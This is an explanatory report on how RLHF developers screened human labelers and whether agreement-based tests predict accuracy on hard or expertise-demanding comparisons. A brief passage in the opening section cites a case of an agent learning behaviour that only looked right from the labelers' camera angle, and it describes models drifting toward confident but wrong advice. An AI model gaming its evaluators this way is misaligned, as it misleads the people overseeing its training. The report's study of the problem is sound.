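# Labeler screening in reinforcement learning from human feedback and evidence of its validity on hard comparisons

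## What labeler screening is and what it would mean for it to work

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training a language model on people's judgments of its outputs. In each comparison, a labeler, a person the developer pays to judge outputs, sees two or more answers to the same request and says which is better. The developer uses many thousands of comparisons to build a statistical model of what labelers prefer, then adjusts the language model to produce more answers of that kind. Some developers have used labeler screening, in which they gave candidates sample items, checked the answers against those of their own researchers, and kept the people who matched well enough.

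### From one choice to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the process for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that came out before ChatGPT. Labelers first wrote sample answers, and the researchers trained the language model to imitate those answers. Next, labelers ranked several of the model's outputs for the same prompt (the text a user types in), and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an output and returns a single score. Finally, they trained the language model to produce outputs that score highly. Labelers ranked four to nine outputs at a time, so each ranking yielded six to thirty-six pairwise comparisons.

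In a hypothetical comparison, a user who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks what she can take for a bad headache. The model produces two answers. Answer A is warm and well organized, and recommends ibuprofen with food and gives a dose. Answer B is two plain sentences that suggest paracetamol and checking with the pharmacist first. Answer B is better because taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding, but the labeler doesn't know this and picks A.

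The reward model already has a score for each answer, and the gap between the two scores predicts the labeler's choice. A gap of zero means even odds. If B is one point ahead, a labeler should choose B about 73 percent of the time. Training shifts the scores toward the labeler's choice, and the shift is larger when that choice was unexpected. With B one point ahead, a choice of A shifts the scores about 2.7 times as much as a choice of B would. The data don't show why the labeler chose A, so the reward model becomes a little more favorable to whatever sets A apart from B, which might be its friendly tone, its length, or the fact that it names a drug and a dose. The language model then answers new prompts, the reward model scores those answers without a labeler checking them, and confident dosing advice becomes slightly more common.

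One wrong label among tens of thousands of comparisons does no measurable damage, and training tolerates a good many. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped the winner and the loser in a share of the pairs in a public preference dataset, then trained reward models on the altered data. With a tenth of the labels swapped, the share of pairs that the reward model ranked correctly fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The margin between preferred and rejected outputs halved only when between a sixth and a third of the labels were swapped, depending on the model. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) measured the effect on the language model itself. When fewer than 30 percent of labels were wrong, ten more points of error lowered performance by less than ten points; above 40 percent, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30.

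Those experimenters added the errors themselves, however, and labelers' own errors may not be spread so evenly. According to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), complex or ambiguous prompts draw more disagreement than others. Some mistakes also lean in a known direction. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) cites work in which people favored assertive outputs over factual ones, because facts are hard to judge without outside help. It also cites an older case in which a computer-controlled agent learned behavior that looked right only from the labelers' camera angle. If most labelers take the confident medical answer for the correct one, their errors all push the same way, and collecting more labels makes the problem worse. The usual check, testing the reward model on further choices by the same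 labelers, would not catch this because it measures how well the model predicts those choices, mistakes included.

### What a screening test compares

Developers began screening labelers because labelers' choices often differed from those of researchers. Kaufmann and colleagues recount that in OpenAI's first experiments with RLHF on language models, researchers choosing among four outputs agreed with each other about 60 percent of the time, but with their labelers only 38 or 46 percent of the time, depending on the task. The labelers liked the resulting summaries, but the researchers were disappointed. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) later gave labelers a paid training round and kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) lists agreement with experts and agreement among labelers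 as the two standard criteria for screening.

A screening test is a set of sample items that a candidate must complete before the developer admits them to the labeling work. The gold label for each item is the correct answer, which researchers or experts fix in advance. The agreement rate is the share of items on which two people give the same answer, or on which a person's answer matches the gold label. How to interpret this rate depends on the number of options, because someone who guesses will match the gold label half the time with two options and a quarter of the time with four. An agreement rate of 46 percent is therefore well above guessing in a four-way comparison but slightly below it in a two-way one.

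Accuracy, unlike agreement, is the share of items on which a labeler's answer is correct by a standard that depends on neither the labelers nor the researchers' preferences. Papers sometimes conflate the two. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, measure "labeler accuracy" as labelers' agreement with the researchers. This may be harmless for most summaries, but it could do a lot of harm in the warfarin case. If the researcher who wrote the gold label also liked answer A, a candidate who picks A gains a point and a pharmacist who picks B loses one.

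Whether this is a flaw in the test depends on what the developer wants labelers for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Labelers can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, supply evidence about something the designers do not already know, or decide with some authority of their own as representatives of the public. Coyne argues that gold labels from the designers test for the first role, and InstructGPT fits that role. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study." On that view, a labeler who disagrees with the researchers is wrong, and the test only needs to measure agreement.

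The same researchers, though, told labelers to check that outputs were truthful. Coyne's account allows for this too, since a developer may want the model to tell the truth, including truths the developer's own staff would miss. In that case, the developer should choose labelers for their ability to find the truth. Agreement with the researchers is then a proxy for accuracy, and someone has to show that it predicts accuracy well.

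### Two ways for a comparison to be hard

Some comparisons, called close comparisons, are hard because the outputs are similar in quality or because the criteria conflict. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers compare summaries of Reddit posts, including one from a young man who wanted tips for a first date at the beach. Two summaries of his post could be equally accurate and equally long, but one could mention that he is nervous and leave out that the couple will cycle there, while the other does the reverse. Labelers were told to consider six qualities, from capturing the essence of the post to matching its style, and to give more weight to those higher on the list, but also that there were no firm rules for trading one against another. On the hardest pairs, the researchers themselves agreed with each other only about 65 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent on the easiest.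 When they had discussed the comparisons, they agreed about 95 percent of the time, which could mean that discussion brought out things one of them had missed or that they had settled on a convention.

So "correct" is disputable here. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that one labeler may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another actionable. They can each apply their reading with perfect consistency and still disagree, without anyone having made a mistake. Other labelers have no settled view and form one on the spot. The choice of which labelers to keep also affects the results. When Ghafouri and colleagues dropped the least consistent labelers from existing data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. A developer could score a close comparison against the considered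 view of a panel, the wishes of the person who wrote the post, or the developer's own taste. All are defensible, and a labeler's score would depend on which one the developer picked. For comparisons like these, testing for agreement with the researchers is not unreasonable.

An expertise-demanding comparison is hard because the labeler may lack the knowledge, or the ability to check, needed to tell which output is better. In the warfarin pair, one answer is clearly better whatever anyone prefers, because ibuprofen raises the bleeding risk and the error is in the very advice the user asked for, but the labeler may not be able to recognize the error. When an error is slight and the faulty answer is much more useful, labelers need a rule for deciding which answer is better. In their final evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues let labelers favor the much more helpful output except in high-stakes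 domains, including medical advice.

There is fairly good evidence that laypeople do have this difficulty. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had four physicians grade AI answers to real patients' questions, then showed answers to members of the public. Participants rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as doctors' answers. The grading was coarse, since an answer counted as low-accuracy if most of the physicians marked it "maybe" or worse. Participants also rated answers one at a time instead of choosing between two, and were not selected for skill at judging model outputs. The study doesn't show whether a test could identify people who are better at judging these answers.

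Hiring experts doesn't entirely solve the problem, because they may lack the means to check an answer, or may know it is wrong and still prefer it. For *MedFabric* (2026), three people with biomedical training looked at 120 pairs of medical answers, each with a snippet of retrieved evidence. One answer in each pair had been fabricated by a small change of wording. When the snippet lacked the fact that would have exposed the fabrication, they did barely better than chance. For *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026), more than 700 clinicians made 26,804 comparisons and also scored the answers for accuracy and harmlessness. The model they preferred most received failing accuracy scores in 18 percent of ratings, while the one in third place received them in about 3 percent. The models did not all face the same cases, so these figures do not rank them. Within the comparisons,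 however, surface traits such as length and clarity also explained slightly more of the clinicians' choices than their own scores for accuracy and harmlessness did.

### The validity question

Validity is the degree to which a screening result predicts a labeler's accuracy on hard comparisons. A developer who relies on a screening test needs to know whether candidates who score higher also judge hard comparisons more accurately, and whether those who pass are accurate enough.

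A screening test can identify the better labelers without ensuring that they are accurate enough, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose people who pass get 62 percent of two-way medical comparisons right and people who fail get 52 percent. The test has ranked the two groups correctly, but the developer has hired a team that is wrong 38 percent of the time. If both groups instead got 90 percent right, the team would be accurate, but the developer could have chosen it at random. There is no general answer to how much accuracy is enough. The experiments with swapped labels suggest that a reward model can tolerate a fair number of scattered errors, but they are much weaker evidence that it can tolerate errors that all favor the more fluent answer.

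An ideal study would record screening scores and accuracy on hard items for the same people. The researchers would test every candidate and then let all of them do the labeling work, or at least those who passed and a random share of those who failed. If only those who passed did the work, their screening scores would cluster near the top, and the researchers wouldn't learn how the others would have judged. Specialists from outside the developer's team, with references open and time to read them, would have to provide the answers to items that demand expertise. The researchers would need to score close comparisons separately, against a standard they declared beforehand. Working conditions also affect how hard an item is, since a labeler with ten minutes and a drug-interaction checker may find the warfarin comparison easy.

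Ouyang and colleagues used part of this design. They hired a second group of labelers from the same vendors without giving them the screening test, and they reported which models that group preferred and how often its members agreed with one another. They did not report either group's accuracy. Other developers have published less. In its account of what developers disclose, *Decoding Alignment* (2025) notes that Meta described its tests of labelers in some detail but did not make clear whether the people who supplied preferences had taken them.

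The remaining evidence is indirect. Developers' papers describe what the tests contained, and statistical analysis can show how much a test of a given length can measure. Some developers also tracked how often labelers agreed with researchers once they started work. This evidence comes from screened labelers themselves, but it doesn't show whether either side was correct. Expert audits, in which people with more knowledge or time recheck labelers' judgments, come closer to measuring accuracy. So do studies that test capable non-experts on difficult questions with known answers, and sandwiching experiments, in which non-experts supervise a model more capable than they are and experts or an answer key check the result. Most participants in these last two kinds of study never took a labeler screening test, so their results apply to screened labelers only to the extent that the two groups are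 similar.

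## How developers tested labelers before hiring them

### The disagreement that prompted screening

OpenAI researchers began testing labelers themselves after a disappointing result in 2019. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) describes how they trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to continue passages of fiction in a happy or vividly descriptive style, and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. Their labelers came through Scale AI, a data-labeling company. A labeler saw four outputs at a time and picked the best. The researchers explained what "best" meant by giving Scale a few lines of instructions and about 100 comparisons that they had answered themselves.

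The paper gives conflicting figures for how often researchers and labelers agreed. Kaufmann and colleagues quote the rates from the body of the paper, which are 38 percent on happy continuations and 46 percent on Reddit summaries. In the appendix, those are the rates at which labelers agreed with each other, while a researcher and a labeler agreed on 44 percent of continuations and 38 percent of summaries, and two researchers agreed on 62 and 61 percent. The appendix is probably right, since it also describes the method, in which two researchers labeled each of 100 items that five labelers had already labeled.

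In both versions, labelers agreed with researchers much less often than researchers agreed with each other. According to the appendix, agreement between labelers and researchers was 13 to 19 percentage points above chance, while agreement among researchers was 36 or 37 points above chance.

The appendix also contains some evidence of why. On happy continuations, a labeler agreed with a researcher more often than with another labeler, as one would expect if everyone had the same aim and the labelers were just less consistent. On summaries, a labeler agreed with another labeler more often than with a researcher, which suggests that labelers shared a standard the researchers did not hold. The margins of error are wide enough that this could be chance, but the trained models' behavior supports the same explanation. The summarizer for Reddit posts copied whole sentences from its source 71 percent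 of the time, and the one for news articles did so 98 percent of the time. Labelers preferred these summaries to human-written ones for 96 percent of the Reddit posts and 84 percent of the news articles.

Ziegler and colleagues gave two explanations. They had told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but hadn't told them to penalize copying, and a copied sentence is usually true. They also suspected that some labelers were looking mainly for copied text, because this is much faster than checking a summary against the whole article.

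Scale checked quality by teaching the task to a few labelers it trusted, having them answer a large number of items, and keeping the items on which several of them agreed. It then mixed these benchmark items into freelancers' work and dropped the freelancers who did badly on them. It only sometimes compared answers with gold labels from the researchers. If the trusted labelers also rewarded copying, a freelancer who did the same would have passed. Keeping only the items on which trusted labelers agreed probably also removed many close comparisons, so a freelancer's benchmark results would have been weak evidence of how they handled those.

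The check was slow, too. OpenAI was retraining the reward model as labels came in, so by the time Scale identified a poor labeler, some of that person's choices could already be in the training data. The check was also expensive, because the researchers did not use the answers to benchmark items in their experiments, and Scale threw away the work of people who failed. For a short training run, this unused work could cost more than the labels the researchers used.

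Ziegler and colleagues noticed in their own labeling that two careful people can pick different summaries from a set of four, because each summary may have something different wrong with it. This makes a careless labeler hard to tell from an honest one who weighs the faults differently. The researchers suggested asking labelers to describe a problem with a summary or propose a correction, since two people who named different problems could each recognize that the other's was real. Later screening tests still relied mostly on whether choices matched.

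### Teaching labelers the researchers' standard

For the next round of summarization work, Stiennon and colleagues took over the selection of labelers. They aimed for summaries "as good as possible, according to our judgments," and said they hired labelers because they didn't have time to do all the comparisons themselves. They first did many comparisons, hired a handful of labelers to do the same, and discussed the disagreements. After that, they wrote instructions and recruited a larger group through the labeling services Scale and Lionbridge and the freelance marketplace Upwork.

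The paid training round used a shared set of summaries. For some comparisons, candidates immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers did not publish the speed or agreement rate candidates had to reach, how many comparisons the round contained, or how many people failed it.

Because of the feedback, this process trains candidates as much as it tests them. A candidate could arrive with a different idea of a good summary, learn what the researchers liked, and pass. That is useful if the labelers' job is to extend the designers' judgment, the first of Coyne's three roles. But it makes a passing score harder to interpret, because the score combines what candidates could already do with what they had just learned about the researchers' taste. A candidate might quickly learn that the researchers want a summary to include the poster's question without getting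 any better at noticing false statements.

The speed requirement probably did little harm on this task. OpenAI paid by the hour, so labelers gained nothing by rushing, and the post contained everything they needed to judge a summary. The requirement would do more harm on a question like the one about warfarin and headache pills. Reading the two answers takes a minute, but finding out that one is dangerous may take ten, so a candidate who looks things up will seem slow.

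### Four criteria for InstructGPT

OpenAI needed labelers for a much wider range of work on InstructGPT. Users had sent OpenAI requests for stories, advertisements, advice, translations and facts, and some touched on violence, sex or politics. The company designed its screening test to select labelers who were good at spotting potentially harmful outputs and sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups.

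Candidates faced four criteria:

- **Flagging sensitive speech.** The researchers collected prompts and outputs, some of which could provoke strong negative feelings by being, for example, toxic, sexual, violent or political. They labeled these themselves and measured how often a candidate agreed.
- **Ranking outputs.** Candidates ranked several outputs for the same user prompt by overall quality, and the researchers compared the rankings with their own.
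- **Writing answers to sensitive prompts.** Candidates answered a small number of prompts that called for a nuanced reply. The researchers graded each answer from 1 to 7 and averaged the grades.
- **Self-assessment.** Candidates said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so it used this question to help assemble a team with a broad range between them.

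OpenAI set cut-offs of 75 percent agreement on the flags, 75 percent agreement on the rankings, and a score of 6 out of 7 on the written answers. The cut-offs were soft because the self-assessment could not be scored objectively, and the researchers used their judgment to make the final choice from anonymized results. The final team had about 40 people. The researchers did not report how many people applied, how many items each part contained, or how many applicants met all the cut-offs.

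Three of the four criteria are about sensitive content, which was a small part of the job. Labelers marked about 7 percent of the prompts used to train the reward model as sensitive, in the part of the data where they recorded this. Outputs can be offensive even when the prompt is harmless, so the share of the work involving sensitive content was somewhat larger. Still, only the ranking exercise was relevant to most comparisons.

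It is also unclear what the ranking exercise rewarded. "Overall quality" does not specify how much a factual error should count against an otherwise useful answer. OpenAI told labelers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. It did not say which order its researchers followed when they made the gold rankings. A candidate who marked down a helpful answer because it contained an error might have gained points if the researchers put truthfulness first and lost points if they put helpfulness first.

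The four criteria tested subject knowledge only when a ranking item happened to require it. Of the 19 labelers who answered a voluntary survey, nearly nine in ten had a university degree and more than a third had a master's, but none had a doctorate. OpenAI did not report what they had studied.

### Testing whether labelers can check evidence

DeepMind published the pass rate of its labeler test, which most developers have not done. In 2022 it trained GopherCite, a model that answers questions and supports its answers with passages quoted from web pages. Labelers judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quoted passage supported it, then said which of two answers they preferred.

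DeepMind recruited labelers on a crowdsourcing platform and accepted only people in the UK who spoke English as their first language and had at least an undergraduate degree. In the first round, 100 of them judged 20 comparisons that the researchers had already judged. To pass, a candidate had to agree with the researchers at least 85 percent of the time on plausibility, support and preference, leaving out ties, and 24 candidates did. Three more rounds brought the pool to 113 people, whom the researchers called "super raters" and who supplied all the training data.

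The questions came from a public set of queries people had typed into Google. One query in that set asked for a town in West Yorkshire, on the River Aire, with a rugby league team. GopherCite answered "Castleford" and quoted a sentence saying the town is home to the Castleford Tigers. The published judgment is that the answer is plausible but not supported, presumably because the sentence mentions neither the river nor the county. A labeler can see this without knowing Yorkshire, but must read closely and apply a strict standard of support. Many of the 76 people who failed may have applied a more lenient one. DeepMind did not report which of the three judgments these people failed on.

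Leaving ties out of the score also made the preference part easier, because a comparison is about as close as it can be when a judge calls the two answers equal.

DeepMind told labelers to judge answers only from the evidence shown and not to look anything up, and the interface hid the web address. This suits a test of whether a quotation supports an answer, but a supported answer can still be false. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. The published ratings mark the answer as plausible and supported, but not true. DeepMind's researchers acknowledged that their format encouraged this, since it would be hard to find a page stating that Red Bull does not make wings grow. A labeler could agree with the researchers on every judgment of support and still approve this false answer.

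For some evaluations, including the one with the Red Bull question, DeepMind used a wider pool of people who had not taken the 20-item test. They took only an attention check of four examples, which the researchers had written to be easy for anyone who understood the task. DeepMind discarded the data of anyone who got fewer than three right. About 85 percent passed, compared with 24 percent for the longer test. DeepMind used the attention check to remove people who had not understood the instructions, and the longer test to find people who shared the researchers' interpretation of them.

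### Longer tests at Meta and a mathematics test at OpenAI

For Llama 2, released in 2023, Meta gave candidates four tests. The first covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing. The second covered sensitive topics, ranking answers and writing answers, and candidates had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80 percent of the questions. The third covered the quality of answers. Members of Meta's team first responded to its 31 questions, some of which asked for a grade for a single answer and others for a ranking of several. Candidates passed if they matched the team's preferences on at least 27 questions (87 percent). In the fourth, candidates wrote answers to prompts of their choice, and Meta's staff graded the answers.

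Meta's screening was more demanding than anything OpenAI reported for InstructGPT, and the reading and writing tests at least measure skills that do not depend on the team's taste. The 31 questions about quality, like the earlier tests, measure agreement with the team. Meta did not publish a pass rate or say clearly who took the tests.

OpenAI's labeler test for PRM800K, a 2023 dataset, is closer to a test of accuracy. For the dataset, labelers marked each step of a model's solution to a math problem as positive, negative or neutral, rather than comparing outputs. A neutral step was correct and reasonable but made no progress toward the solution. OpenAI used the labels to train a reward model that scores individual steps.

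One published solution shows the kind of error labelers had to look for. The problem asks for the average test score when twenty students score 80, eight score 90 and two score 100. The model sets up the sum correctly, but when it tries to simplify, it counts twenty-one scores of 80 and only one of 100, and gets 83.33 instead of 84. The step reads smoothly, but anyone can confirm that it is wrong by doing the arithmetic, without relying on the opinion of OpenAI's researchers.

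Before the main phase, every labeler had to complete 30 quality-control questions. The researchers had marked the steps in each solution that a labeler could reasonably call incorrect, and OpenAI admitted only people who agreed with these gold labels at least 75 percent of the time. In each of the ten rounds that followed, it randomly mixed another 10 to 20 such problems into the work, and it removed labelers whose quality fell too far. It also used the results to write teaching material about common mistakes.

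Even here the gold labels left some room for opinion, since two people can differ over which step is the first to go wrong, but they left less than judgments of a summary's quality do. OpenAI also gave labelers the correct final answer to each problem, though not a worked solution, so they could tell when a solution had failed and only had to find where. Someone judging ordinary chat answers would not have that help. A comparable test for the warfarin question would tell the candidate that one of the answers is dangerous and ask which sentence makes it so.

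The labeling was hard in a way similar to comparisons that require expertise. In the main phase, OpenAI selected solutions that reached a wrong answer but that its reward model had scored highly, so labelers mostly saw mistakes the reward model had missed. Only about 13 percent of the solutions in that phase ended in the right answer. OpenAI did not say whether it drew the 30 screening questions from the same supply. If it did, this was probably the hardest screening test that any of these developers used. Either way, passing would be evidence of skill at checking mathematics, and it is uncertain how much of that skill carries over to judging medical or legal advice.

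### What developers have disclosed since

Some of the more specific recent accounts of screening come from outside the largest companies. HREF, a December 2024 benchmark that measures how well models follow instructions, gave 50 candidates ten pairs of answers, required nine correct choices, and kept 16 people. HREF reports choosing pairs that were easy to tell apart. In 2025, PLLuM, which built a family of Polish language models, and POLLUX, a project for evaluating models in Russian, tested their labelers against labels from experts.

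In the tests at OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta, the people building the model also decided which answers were right. Using experts for the gold labels fixes this weakness, but how much it helps depends on whether the experts know each item's subject. An expert in linguistics or in writing labeler instructions may miss the drug interaction in the warfarin comparison, just as the researchers might.

The companies with the most capable models have disclosed less. When Anthropic released Claude 4 in May 2025, it said workers on outside data platforms help improve its models by selecting preferred answers and testing safety, and that it expects those platforms to offer fair pay and safe working conditions. It did not describe a test that the workers had to pass. The platforms may well test people, and the developers may see the scores, but outsiders cannot assess a test if its questions and passing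 score are private.

A developer can also rely on credentials, hiring doctors to judge medical answers and programmers to judge code. A medical license is better evidence of medical knowledge than 20 comparisons marked by machine learning researchers, but weaker evidence of how someone will choose between two answers. The clinicians whom Elhassan and colleagues studied had the relevant training, yet their choices still tracked length and clarity. A developer who hires specialists therefore still has a reason to test them.

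### How hard the test items were

HREF's ten easy pairs are a reasonable way to remove careless people, because a candidate who picks a plainly worse answer was probably not reading. But a careful candidate with no medical knowledge could get all ten right and still wrongly choose the ibuprofen answer. DeepMind's attention check has the same limitation, as do Scale's benchmark items to a lesser extent, since Scale kept only items that several people had agreed on.

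OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind did not report how difficult their main screening tests were. Stiennon and colleagues could have done so, because they knew that two summaries from the same trained model were harder to compare than one written by a model and one written by a person. But they did not say how many pairs of each kind candidates saw in training.

Researchers at OpenAI agreed with each other on only about 65 percent of the hardest summary pairs. A researcher who took a test made entirely of such pairs, marked against a colleague's answers, would on average have scored below the 75 percent cut-off that OpenAI later used for InstructGPT candidates, and well below the cut-offs of 85 or 87 percent at DeepMind and Meta. This comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but it suggests that either the tests turned away many people who judged as well as the researchers, or most of the items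 were much easier than the hardest comparisons in the work.

Screening tests can be expected to contain easier items because a developer needs a gold label it can defend to mark each one. Researchers may disagree on the label for a close comparison, and they may not know the answer to one that requires expertise. A developer that drops every item its staff disagree about will remove many of these harder comparisons, even if it doesn't intend to make the test easy.

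The table sets out the tests for which developers published at least some details.

| Test | Items | Who set the gold labels | Cut-off | Who passed | Reported difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-2 experiments (2019) | Benchmark items mixed into the work | Trusted labelers at Scale AI, sometimes the researchers | Not reported | Not reported | Items on which several trusted labelers agreed |
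| OpenAI, Reddit summaries (2020) | Shared comparisons, with feedback on some | Researchers | Minimum speed and agreement, values not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| OpenAI, InstructGPT (2022) | Sensitive-speech flags, rankings, written answers, self-assessment | Researchers | Soft: 75% on flags, 75% on rankings, 6 out of 7 for writing | About 40 hired, number of candidates not reported | Not reported |
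| DeepMind, GopherCite (2022) | 20 comparisons of answers with quoted evidence | Researchers | 85% on each of three judgments | 24 of 100 in the first round, 113 people after four rounds | Not reported |
| Meta, Llama 2 (2023) | Four tests, including 31 questions on answer quality | Members of Meta's team | More than 26 of the 31 | Not reported | Not reported |
| OpenAI, PRM800K (2023) | 30 mathematics questions, labeled step by step | Researchers | 75% | Not reported | Not reported |
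| HREF (2024) | 10 pairs of answers | HREF's developers, who chose pairs with a clear winner | 9 of 10 | 16 of 50 | Easy by design |

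## What a short agreement test can and cannot measure

### How much luck decides who passes

A candidate's score on a short test depends partly on luck. Someone who would agree with the researchers on 75 percent of all the comparisons they could set may happen to get 20 that suit them, agree on 17 (85 percent), and look like a stronger candidate. The binomial distribution gives the probability of each possible score, given the number of items and the candidate's true agreement rate, meaning the rate over an unlimited supply of similar items. It assumes that the candidate is equally likely to agree on every item and that one answer doesn't affect the next.

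The table shows the calculated chance of passing two tests. One requires 17 correct answers out of 20, the 85 percent cut-off in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), the GopherCite paper. The other requires 23 out of 30, the lowest score that meets the 75 percent cut-off in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), the PRM800K paper.

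| True agreement rate | Chance of 17 or more out of 20 | Chance of 23 or more out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing between two options) | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 65% | 4% | 12% |
| 75% | 23% | 51% |
| 85% | 65% | 93% |
| 95% | 98% | Over 99.9% |

Candidates whose true rate is exactly at the cut-off fail the 20-item test about a third of the time, and those ten points below it pass nearly a quarter of the time. How much these errors matter depends on who applies. Suppose a quarter of applicants have a true rate of 85 percent and the rest have a rate of 75 percent. The calculated share of stronger applicants among those who pass would be 49 percent for the 20-item test and 38 percent for the 30-item test, which has a lower cut-off. Both shares are above the original 25 percent, but more than half of those who pass would still come from the weaker group.

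The same arithmetic makes DeepMind's pass rate harder to interpret. DeepMind admitted 24 of its first 100 candidates, but about 27 would have passed if all 100 had been equally good, with a true agreement rate of 85 percent on each of the three judgments. This estimate assumes that each judgment was scored on 20 items and that luck on one was independent of luck on the others. The candidates surely did differ. Luck on the three judgments was also probably correlated, which would raise the expected number of passes. The pass rate alone can't show how much of the selection was skill, but testing the same candidates on a second set of items would have.

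Psychologists have studied this problem in clinical questionnaires, where a short test may decide whether a patient gets treatment. In *On the Consistency of Individual Classification Using Short Scales*, Emons, Sijtsma and Meijer (2007) simulated tests of different lengths and measured what share of a group each test would classify correctly nearly every time, for example in at least 90 percent of repetitions. Tests with up to 15 items met this standard for at most half the group. Tests with 20 or 40 items did much better, but their results for people very close to the cut-off were still close to chance. By calculation, the 17-out-of-20 test misses the 90 percent standard for people whose true agreement rate is between about 70 and 91 percent, which may well include most of the people a developer would consider hiring.

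Longer tests narrow this zone. With 100 items and the same 85 percent cut-off, a candidate with a true rate of 75 percent would pass only about 1 percent of the time. *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, 2013) examined how many control questions to use when workers estimate quantities such as prices. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) reports their rule of thumb as the square root of the number of labels each worker provides. By that rule, 20 items would be about right for someone who will do 400 comparisons, and 100 for someone who will do 10,000. The rule comes from a different kind of task, so it is only a rough guide to preference labeling.

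Real test items vary in difficulty, although the binomial calculation assumes they are all equally hard. This variation makes little difference to the role of luck. *Effects of Item Difficulty Heterogeneity*, a report from the American testing organization ACT, found that methods for estimating how consistently short tests classify people were no more distorted when difficulty varied widely than when it was uniform. Variation in difficulty does, however, greatly affect what a passing score means.

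### What short tests do well

Short tests are very good at removing people who aren't trying. Someone who clicks at random would pass the 17-out-of-20 test about once in 800 attempts, and would get at least nine out of ten on HREF's easy pairs about once in 93. The tests also catch candidates who have misread the instructions and consistently pick the worse answer. Both groups can do a lot of damage, and a developer can find them with half an hour of work per candidate.

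In one simulation in *Cheaper and Better* (2015), 31 workers labeled 1,000 items, and the requester had only ten control questions to judge each worker. Combining the answers of a few well-chosen workers, always fewer than ten, gave better results than spending the whole budget on more workers. However, the workers varied widely in accuracy, and by calculation the average worker was right only about 53 percent of the time on two-option items. Ten questions are enough to sort a pool like that, but they would be less useful to a developer whose applicants are all graduates who read carefully.

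The share of people an easy check removes also depends on the pool. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022) used catch trials, items that look like the real task but that anyone making an honest attempt should get right. Workers whose accuracy on these fell below 60 percent after at least five trials were barred, which removed only 6.2 percent of workers. This low rate suggests that most workers were making an effort, but it doesn't show that they were skilled at the task.

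A short test can also train labelers. DeepMind showed its labelers the correct answers to the attention check, with reasons, as soon as they had answered, and Menick and colleagues counted this as further training. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) describes gold questions being used elsewhere to both test and train workers. A few worked examples can show a candidate more clearly than a page of instructions that a quotation must support the whole answer, or that copying the source counts as a fault. For close comparisons, where the developer mostly wants labelers to apply its own standard, this training may be the most valuable part of a test.

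*Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (2021) points out that when a requester pays only the candidates who pass a screening test, those who fail are not paid for their work. Paying all candidates, as OpenAI did in its training round for summaries, makes longer tests fairer but more expensive for the developer.

### How guessing on hard items goes unnoticed

A careful candidate with no specialist knowledge might agree with the gold labels on 95 percent of easy items but only be able to guess on hard ones. On a test of 27 easy items and three hard ones, she can expect 25.65 points from the easy items and 1.5 from the hard ones, for a total of 27.15 out of 30, or 90.5 percent. A candidate who gets 95 percent of both kinds right can expect 28.5. The difference is 1.35 points, and either candidate's score would often vary by more than that from one test to another.

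With a 75 percent cut-off, the candidate who guesses on hard items would pass 99.8 percent of the time. With an 85 percent cut-off (26 out of 30), she would pass about 88 percent of the time. These calculations assume that the answers are independent and that each hard item has two options. Scoring only her three hard answers wouldn't help much, since a guesser gets at least two of the three right half the time.

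Each easy item that the developer replaces with a hard one lowers her score by only 0.45 points on average. Her expected score would fall below 85 percent if seven of the 30 items were hard, and below 75 percent if 14 were. Even with 14 hard items, her calculated chance of passing would still be about 45 percent.

Scoring the hard items separately works better. The number of hard items the developer needs depends on how well knowledgeable candidates would do on them. Suppose the developer wants to reject nine out of ten guessers and keep nine out of ten knowledgeable candidates. If knowledgeable candidates get 90 percent of hard items right, nine hard items are enough, with a passing score of seven. If they get 80 percent right, the developer needs 19 items, and if they get only 65 percent right, about 70. So a developer could detect guessing with a test no longer than those already in use,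 but only if most of the items were hard, the gold labels were right, and knowledgeable candidates did much better than guessers.

Guessing raises scores on mixed tests even when the developer doesn't sort the items by difficulty. In *An Approach to Measuring the Achievement or Proficiency of an Examinee* (1980), Wilcox studied school tests meant to show whether a pupil has mastered 80 percent of a set of skills. If each item shows without error whether the pupil has a skill, about 29 items can separate pupils who have mastered 70 percent from those who have mastered 90 percent, with 90 percent certainty. If pupils might instead guess correctly on up to 30 percent of the items they don't know and slip on up to 10 percent of those they do, the test needs 2,621 items for the same certainty. The number is so large because a pupil who knows 70 percent of the skills and guesses correctly on 30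 percent of the rest scores 79 percent on average, one point below the pass mark.

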